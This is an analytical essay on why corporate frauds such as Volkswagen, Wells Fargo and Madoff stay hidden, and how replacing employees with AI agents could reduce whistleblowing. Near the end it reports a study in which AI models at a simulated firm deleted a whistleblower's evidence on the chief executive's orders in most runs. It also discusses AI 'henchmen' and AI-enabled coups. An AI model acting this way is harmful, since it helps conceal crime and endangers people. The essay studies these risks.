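Staff can stay silent this long without being unusually loyal. If ten people had known for the 16 years from 1992 to 2008, the chance that none of them would have leaked the secret is 20% if each had a 1% chance of leaking it each year, and 85% if each had a 0.1% chance.

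### Volkswagen's engineers

Volkswagen's emissions fraud needed more people because engineers had to develop the software, test it and adapt it for new models. The main account of what they knew is the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017.

In 2006, supervisors in the company's engine development department realised they could not build a diesel engine that met American emissions limits and still appealed to customers. They decided to use software that recognised when a car was in an official test. The software switched the pollution controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and about 11 million cars worldwide had similar software.

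Engineers objected almost immediately. In the autumn of 2006 some of them, backed by their supervisors, took their concerns to a more senior manager who could have stopped the fraud. He decided to go ahead with the project and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The public didn't hear of the fraud until nine years later.

Outsiders discovered the problem by measuring the cars' emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test diesel cars on the road. In 2014 the researchers published results for two Volkswagen models. One emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other up to 20 times, but the researchers did not know why.

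American regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than a year, and the company gave false technical explanations. In August 2015 an employee ignored his superiors' instructions and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the deception on 3 September, and the Environmental Protection Agency announced it on 18 September. An insider helped confirm the deception, but only after outsiders had found evidence the company could not explain.

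Nobody has published a full count of the people who knew about the software. The statement of facts records that about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted documents once they expected an investigation. Some of them may have learned of the software only then, and other people who knew may have deleted nothing. Far fewer people have been convicted. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017. On 26 May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers and engineers of fraud. It sentenced two to prison, for four and a half years and for two years and seven months, and gave the other two suspended sentences. The verdicts were open to appeal.

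If 40 people had known from 2006 to 2015, they would have had 360 person-years in which to go to the authorities or the press. With a leak rate of 1% per person per year, the chance that nobody would do so is about 3%, but with a rate of 0.1% it is 70%. Either the rate was near the bottom of the range estimated earlier for companies, or the engineers' decisions were not independent. They had seen what happened when colleagues objected, which would have discouraged all of them.

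### Wells Fargo's thousands

At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers set sales targets that many staff could not meet honestly, and employees across the branches opened accounts or ordered cards for customers who had not asked for them. In a 2020 settlement with the Justice Department, the bank paid $3 billion and accepted that these practices had lasted from 2002 to 2016.

Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over improper sales between 2011 and 2016. The number who knew must have been larger, since colleagues in a small branch could see how others met their targets. Most of them probably knew about their own branch but not the national scale of the problem, though one branch's false accounts were enough for a usable complaint.

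The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* by the bank's independent directors (2017) describes many complaints. An internal memo from 2004 recorded that cases of staff cheating to meet sales targets had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. It recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the targets. The bank kept them, and its managers generally treated each case as one employee's misconduct.

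The information also reached the government. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large American banks, reviewed its own conduct in 2017. It found that its officials had raised 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives with the bank's head of retail banking in January 2010, but it found no record that they had investigated the cause.

Some employees were punished for speaking up. A Wells Fargo manager in Los Angeles lost his job in 2010 after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and to the bank's ethics hotline. In 2017 the Labor Department ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay him about $5.4 million.

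In December 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* published *Wells Fargo's pressure-cooker sales culture comes at a cost*, based partly on interviews with 28 former and seven current employees. The city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015. The scandal became national news only in September 2016, when the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. According to the independent directors, the board first learned from that settlement that the bank had dismissed 5,300 people. In 2015, managers had told a board committee that the number was 230.

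### What the complaints achieved

The table compares the three frauds. The numbers of people are the best official counts available, but they measure different things.

| | Madoff | Volkswagen | Wells Fargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved | 15 convicted, some of them for lesser offences | About 40 deleted documents | About 5,300 dismissed |
| Time until the public learned of it | At least 16 years | About 9 years | About 11 years |
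| Insiders who objected | Two programmers, whom Madoff paid to stay quiet | Engineers, from 2006 | Hundreds of employees, from the early 2000s |
| Warnings that failed | Six complaints to the SEC | Objections to a senior manager | Complaints to managers, the hotline and the regulator |
| What exposed it | Clients' withdrawals and a confession | Road tests by outside researchers | A newspaper with 35 employees as sources, then a lawsuit |

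As the number of people involved rises from 15 to thousands, internal objections become far more common, which is consistent with the leak model. With 5,000 informed insiders and a leak rate of 0.1% a year, the model predicts about five leaks a year, and Wells Fargo's staff made many more complaints than that. But the practice at Wells Fargo still lasted about 11 years before it became public, longer than at Volkswagen.

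The difference between detection and exposure explains much of this. At Volkswagen and Wells Fargo, managers who could have stopped the wrongdoing learned of it early, so by the definition used here it was detected within months at one company and within a few years at the other. Those managers did not act. Having more insiders led to earlier and more frequent detection inside the company, but it did little to expose the fraud as long as complaints reached only people who benefited from it or feared the scandal.

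Wells Fargo treated complaints one at a time, which made it easier to blame individual employees. A manager who receives 700 complaints can dismiss 700 employees without asking whether the sales targets are to blame. When a newspaper combined the accounts of 35 people from different branches, readers could no longer attribute the misconduct to a few dishonest clerks. Having many insiders seems to help detection most when someone outside the chain of command collects their accounts.

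The number of insiders also mattered less than whether outsiders could check the facts. Researchers could measure a Volkswagen's exhaust, and a Wells Fargo customer could notice an account she had not opened. Madoff's clients saw only the statements he sent them, and the SEC could have checked the trades but did not. Madoff's fraud had the fewest insiders of the three and lasted the longest, but we can't tell how much of that was due to the size of the group and how much to outsiders having nothing to test.

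### How far three cases can go

These three frauds are famous partly because they lasted so long. A company where the first complaint led to an investigation within a month would have had no comparable scandal or official inquiry. Cases chosen for their fame will always make it look as if companies ignore complaints, so they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

A fraud with few participants can also be discovered quickly. The American telephone company WorldCom began to record ordinary operating costs as investments in 2001, which inflated its profits by billions of dollars. Only a small group in its finance department arranged the false entries. The company's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, found them and reported them to the board's audit committee. WorldCom announced the fraud in June 2002, little more than a year after it began and in less than a tenth of the time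 Madoff's fraud lasted. The auditors had access to the records and could report to directors who were not part of the fraud.

The three cases disprove the claim that a fraud known to thousands of employees must soon become public. Wells Fargo is well documented and would be enough on its own as a counterexample. The cases also show that such a fraud can stay out of public view when many insiders speak up but nobody in authority acts. Finding out whether complaints in large frauds usually fail this way would require a sample that includes companies where the first complaint worked.

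## How much exposure depends on insiders that AI agents could replace

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little human help, for example by reading files, writing code and sending messages. When a company gives an agent the work of an accountant or an engineer, it loses a person who might have noticed a fraud and told somebody. Ordinary employees expose only a minority of known frauds, so the average effect should be moderate. It could be much larger for frauds that outsiders cannot see.

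### What the employees did at work

In *Internet Appendix for “Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?”*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) summarise the 216 alleged frauds in their sample in alphabetical order. In the first 117 summaries, from 3Com to McKesson, they credit employees with nine exposures. They credit the company itself with five others but note that an employee had made the discovery. The table sorts these 14 cases by the kind of work the employee did.

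| Kind of work | An employee exposed the fraud | An employee found it and the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting and finance | HealthSouth | Cendant, Enterasys, Footstar |
| Reviewing projects or testing products | None | JDN Realty, Ceridian |
| General management | Allegheny Energy, Apria, Dynegy, ICG | None |
| Aircraft maintenance | America West | None |
| Unclear | Citizens Utilities, Columbia/HCA, GTECH | None |

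When companies disclosed the fraud, the employees who found it had mostly been doing routine checks. At Footstar, the head-office accounting group took over some monthly reconciliations from another department in 2002 and found that the figures did not match. At Cendant, accountants taking over the books of a newly merged business noticed irregularities that turned out to be $500 million of false revenue. At JDN Realty, employees doing an ordinary project review discovered that two vice-presidents had secretly received up to $5 million.

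The people who exposed a fraud themselves were more senior. In five of the six cases where their jobs are clear, they were executives, managers or, at Dynegy, a management trainee. HealthSouth's whistleblower was its former chief financial officer. The only manual workers were the mechanics at America West, who complained to a government safety hotline.

The 30 well-known whistleblowers show a similar pattern. Beri and Baker found that roughly 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and at least a third of the whole sample were executives. The company employees they name include John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing, and Peter Rost, a marketing executive at Pfizer. Christoph Meili was a night guard at a Swiss bank, where he found old records waiting to be shredded.

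So if companies replace junior staff first, agents will take over routine checks before they replace most of the people who go to the authorities or the press. A company that replaced 80% of its workforce might lose much less than 80% of the exposure its staff had provided. But 14 cases is a small sample, and a manager who exposes a fraud may have heard about it from a junior accountant.

### Work that agents already do

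*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) lists customer assistance, healthcare support, supply-chain management and coding among the uses of AI agents. Agents are also suited to reconciling accounts and testing software, which consist largely of comparing records. They cannot repair an aircraft or walk a night guard's rounds, and a company still needs people who can sign its accounts and answer for them in court.

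An example from programming suggests how few insiders may be left when AI agents do the work. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, has described porting 535,496 lines of its code (moving them to another language or system) with one engineer supervising. His account shows that a very large program can change without a team reading it line by line. But porting is a favourable task for agents, because the old version shows what the new one has to do, so the account doesn't prove that one engineer can stand in for a whole department.

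This matters for frauds built into software. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, had exempted one customer, the trading firm Alameda Research, from the rules that protected the others' money. Sam Bankman-Fried had founded both companies. Few engineers handled the code, and one of them, FTX's co-founder Gary Wang, admitted in court that he had changed it to give Alameda special privileges.

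According to press reports from 2023, staff at LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX had bought, also found the exemption months before the collapse and raised it internally, without effect. If the reports are right, people who had not written the code could become informed insiders just by having access to it. If AI agents had written and checked the code, FTX might have needed only one engineer who understood the exemption, and LedgerX might have had nobody reading the code.

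The public began to learn of FTX's trouble when the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's finances from a private document. A rival exchange then announced that it would sell its holdings of FTX's own token, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. A study counting who detected each fraud would probably credit the press, although someone must have passed on the document.

### The replacement calculation

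The yearly rate at which frauds come to light has three parts: discoveries by outsiders and by routine checks, reports by the informed employees who remain, and any reports by agents. Let s be the share of discoveries that employees supply today, and r the fraction of that supply that disappears when agents replace them. If the agents report nothing, the new rate, as a fraction of the old one, is:

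(1 − s) + s(1 − r) = 1 − sr

When the discovery rate is constant over time, the median time to discovery is inversely proportional to it, so the reduced rate multiplies the median by 1/(1 − sr). The table applies this factor to the 12-month median in ACFE's survey, assuming that 80% of the employees' contribution is lost (r = 0.8).

| Employees' share of discoveries today | Median time to discovery if every fraud comes out | Share of frauds ever discovered, if it is a third today | Median time among the frauds discovered |
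|---|---|---|---|
| Any share, nobody replaced | 12 months | 33% | 12 months |
| 24% | 15 months | 29% | 13 months |
| 41% | 18 months | 25% | 13 months |
| 50% | 20 months | 23% | 14 months |
| 70% | 27 months | 18% | 15 months |

The 24% is the share of frauds against employers uncovered by employees' tips, and the 41% is employees' share of exposures in American healthcare. The two higher figures are hypothetical and allow for employees who secretly helped someone else detect a fraud.

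Employees are unlikely to account for even 50% of detections. They would reach that share only if they had secretly prompted all 50 detections credited to journalists, industry regulators and the SEC. To reach 70%, they would also have to have prompted 30 of the 76 detections that Dyck and colleagues credited to analysts, auditors, short sellers and others.

Dyck and colleagues' case summaries give a rough idea of how often journalists had inside help. The researchers credit the press with exposing 15 of the first 117 cases. In three of those, the quoted article drew partly on current or former insiders. For example, the *Washington Post* based its AOL Time Warner story partly on confidential documents and interviews with company officials. A fourth article cited unnamed sources, and a fifth relied on a regulator's letter that a newsletter had obtained.

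That is a third of the press cases, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' rule of crediting a newspaper only if its story cites no source. If the same proportion held for all 20 press cases, and employees had prompted every story in that third, the employees' share would rise from 17% to about 22%. The quotations show only the help that journalists acknowledged, so the true share may be higher, but they provide no evidence that it is 70%.

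The last two columns of the table assume that a third of frauds are discovered today, rather than all of them, and that the rest end undiscovered at a steady rate, as in the earlier estimate of leak rates. With employees at 24%, the share of frauds ever discovered falls from 33% to 29%, but the median time to discovery among discovered frauds rises by less than a month. The rise is small because frauds that would have come out late now tend to end before anyone discovers them, so they aren't counted. A survey of known frauds could therefore show almost no change while the number of undiscovered frauds grew.

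The loss is smaller if agents report wrongdoing. If they report half as often as the employees they replaced, the median in the first column rises to 13 months instead of 15 when the employees' share is 24%, and to 17 months instead of 27 when it is 70%.

Other detectors could also make up the difference. To keep the overall rate unchanged, they would have to find frauds about 25% faster if the share is 24%, and almost three times as fast if it is 70%. The 25% increase seems achievable if outsiders use AI to read company filings.

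### Frauds that only insiders can see

The calculation treats all frauds alike, as if an analyst could eventually have found whatever an employee found. If that were true, and each group exposed frauds at a constant rate, frauds would last equally long whoever exposed them. But in Dyck and colleagues' data, the median fraud lasted 0.76 years when analysts exposed it, 1.4 years when employees did and 1.89 years when the SEC did.

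Some of these groups are small, with only ten cases for the SEC, and the researchers capped the length of each fraud at three years. Still, the differences suggest that each group tends to find a different kind of fraud. Analysts, for example, can test a claim about sales but can hardly discover that an official took a bribe.

In the extreme case, only employees can discover 24% of frauds and only other people can discover the rest. If the median time to discovery starts at one year for both groups of frauds and the employees' contribution then falls by 80%, the median rises to five years for the frauds that only employees can discover and stays at one year for the others.

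Across all frauds, the median time to detection would be about 16 months, close to the 15 in the table. The share still hidden after five years would change more, rising from 3% before the replacement to 6% if all frauds are alike, or 14% if employees expose a distinct kind of fraud. For long frauds, it therefore matters more which frauds depend on insiders than what share do on average.

The 18 months in the table shows only how strongly the result depends on the employees' share. It doesn't describe any real group of frauds, because it combines a 12-month estimate that comes mostly from theft with a 41% figure that comes from frauds by large healthcare companies. The 24% counts cases in which the employer found out, but when managers commit fraud on the company's behalf, the loss that matters is of people who would report it outside the company.

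### From one informed employee to none

If each insider independently has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year, cutting the number of informed insiders from 100 to 50 lowers the chance of a leak that year from 63% to 39%. Cutting the number from one to none lowers it from 1% to zero. The first cut reduces the chance of a leak by far more, though the difference between the two cuts may be smaller in practice because some insiders in a large group leave the reporting to others.

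Rewards, legal protection and leniency all work by making an informed person more willing to talk. If they raise the annual leak rate from 1% to 10%, a fraud with one informed insider becomes ten times as likely to leak that year. If AI agents replaced that last insider, these measures would have no effect, and a prosecutor would have nobody to question who could explain what the company intended.

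The number of human insiders rarely reaches zero, since somebody has to tell the agents to falsify the accounts, and participants sometimes talk. According to Dyck and colleagues, a wish to avoid legal liability seems to have played a part in 35% of the cases in which they could name the employee who talked. But a lone participant doesn't face the pressure that broke up the larger cartels in the laboratory, because there is no accomplice who might confess first.

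A fraud that no human knew about would require AI agents to produce false records without being told to, perhaps because a manager set them a profit target and never checked how they met it. As with an unplanned silo, only an inspection could find it.

Agents could also replace people who do not yet know about the fraud but might work it out. In the earlier example of a fraud with ten informed insiders and 190 unwitting contributors, each contributor had a 5% chance per year of working out the truth, and the chance of a leak within five years was 80%. If agents did the work of all 190 contributors and the ten insiders stayed, the chance of a leak would fall by about half, to 39%.

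### Frauds that would not have started

Besides delaying discovery, replacing insiders with AI agents could lead more companies to cheat, because some stay honest for fear that an employee would talk. In the tax model of Kleven and colleagues, if each employee who knows has a 1% chance of leaking and the fine equals the evaded tax, cheating stops paying once 69 employees know. A firm where 100 people would know therefore pays its taxes. If agents that don't leak replace 80 of them, the chance of exposure falls from 63% to 18%, and the firm gains by cheating.

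The calculation of discovery times doesn't account for changes in the number of frauds, since it starts with frauds that already exist. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of frauds rises by 20% and the share discovered falls from 33% to 29%. For every 100 frauds today, 67 stay hidden. There would then be 120 frauds, and about 85 would stay hidden, an increase of more than a quarter. Most of that increase would come from the additional frauds, not the lower rate of discovery.

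Nobody has measured how many companies are honest for this reason. Deterrence probably weakens most in firms like the one in the example, where a small change in the risk of getting caught changes whether the firm cheats. A company whose auditors would catch the fraud anyway has no more reason to cheat than before.

### Whether a company still needs accomplices

Employees can also obstruct a fraud by refusing to help. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may likewise refuse an order. If a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him, he would no longer need anyone's support. The report adds that AI could develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle.

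In one of its scenarios, a company that develops AI builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits as well, but management persuades the company that these would harm productivity. The system carries out legal but unethical instructions that some of those engineers might have refused.

Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that would break the law on behalf of whoever controls them. They argue that developers should design agents to obey the law even when their boss orders otherwise. Forethought recommends similar rules and expects pressure for them, especially in government and the armed forces. A company's bookkeeping software will probably attract less attention.

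The report acknowledges that a coup would require AI far more capable than today's, but a fraud requires much less capable AI. When the two programmers behind Madoff's false records refused to continue, he had to raise their pay to keep them quiet. If an AI agent could have written their programs, he would not have faced the refusal or needed to give the pay rises, and there would have been two fewer witnesses.

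However, the person in charge found a way to continue the fraud after Madoff's programmers refused to help and after Volkswagen's engineers objected. The need for human cooperation was a weaker obstacle in these companies than the argument assumes, so removing it would have changed less. It probably matters more in frauds that never became famous because somebody refused at the start.

Some of the reasons human employees turn against a company also don't apply to software. Among the cases where Dyck and colleagues could name the employee, 29% involved a suit that could bring a reward, and 29% involved a claim of wrongful dismissal. An AI agent cannot lose its job unfairly or go to prison. Whether it reports anything depends on how the developer trained it and what the company tells it to do.

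Rivasseau tested 16 AI models in a simulated cover-up. Each model monitored staff messages at an invented cryptocurrency firm, under instructions to protect its profits and obey its chief executive. In the messages, an employee found evidence of fraud, planned to tell federal investigators and later wrote that he was bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then asked the model to delete the employee's messages. Over ten runs per model, the models complied in 105 of 160 runs, refused without alerting anyone in 39, and tried to get help in 16, including all ten runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Seven models deleted the messages every time and four never did, so a thousand copies of one model may be little more likely to produce a report than a single copy. The test used one extreme story with strong instructions, gave the models no direct way to contact the police, and may have looked artificial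 to some of them. It also dates from January 2026, and newer models may behave differently. The results show that a company could have found an obedient model, but not how often models would report wrongdoing in real workplaces.

### What would still bring a fraud to light

Many outsiders who detected wrongdoing did not need an insider's help. Dyck and colleagues describe how an analyst found weak demand for Gateway's computers by calling dozens of shops. So many customers of First USA, Bank One's credit card business, complained about unfair late fees that the regulator forced Bank One to disclose the problem. Replacing either company's accountants with AI agents would not have prevented these discoveries.

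But outsiders sometimes rely on ordinary staff. Analysts discovered the shortage of pharmacists at CVS by surveying 77 of its pharmacies. If AI agents instructed on what to tell analysts had answered instead, the survey might have revealed less. The calculation assumes that outsiders would find as much after agents replaced employees as before, which is too optimistic where their information comes from talking to employees.

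The supervisors who remain may also know more than the employees whom agents replace. An engineer who oversees all the agents working on a program can see the whole program, while each of 20 programmers might have seen only one part. This would reverse some of the compartmentalization that protects a fraud. If 20 of 100 employees remain as supervisors, and each is twice as likely to expose a fraud as an employee was before, the employees' contribution falls by 60% instead of 80%. With an original employee share of 24%, the median time to discovery is then 14 months.

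A small group of insiders is easier to select and cheaper to keep quiet than a large one. A company willing to spend $2 million a year on silence could give 100 informed employees $20,000 each, or 20 supervisors $100,000 each. It could also choose supervisors who owe their careers to the chief executive. Whether 20 well-informed supervisors are more dangerous to the company than 100 employees with partial knowledge depends on how well it can choose and reward the supervisors.

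If AI agents replace 80 of the 100 employees who know about an ongoing fraud, all 100 could still reveal it, and 80 of them no longer have a salary to protect. Computer Associates, a software company, fired hundreds of workers around the world in late 2000 and early 2001. A dozen of them talked to the *New York Times*, which reported both the disguised layoffs and the company's accounting tricks.

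Employees may be more likely to report wrongdoing even when replacement is only a prospect. The mechanics at America West made their safety complaints while they were negotiating with the airline over its use of outside contractors. A wave of automation could therefore expose more old frauds for a few years, while new frauds would start with fewer witnesses.

Agents could also leave more evidence than people do. A manager can give an accountant a spoken order, but an agent needs an instruction in some recorded form, and the system may store that instruction, the files the agent changed and the messages it sent. The only remaining insider could use these records to prove what happened, as Ted Beatty did with the documents he took from Dynegy. An investigator could also read the order to falsify an entry instead of inferring it from the accounts.

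But the company usually controls these records and decides how long to keep them. At Volkswagen, each employee who deleted documents became another possible witness. With agents, one person might be able to delete everything. A rule requiring an outside party to hold a copy of the logs would prevent this, but somebody would still need a reason to look at them. The SEC, for example, never checked Madoff's trades.
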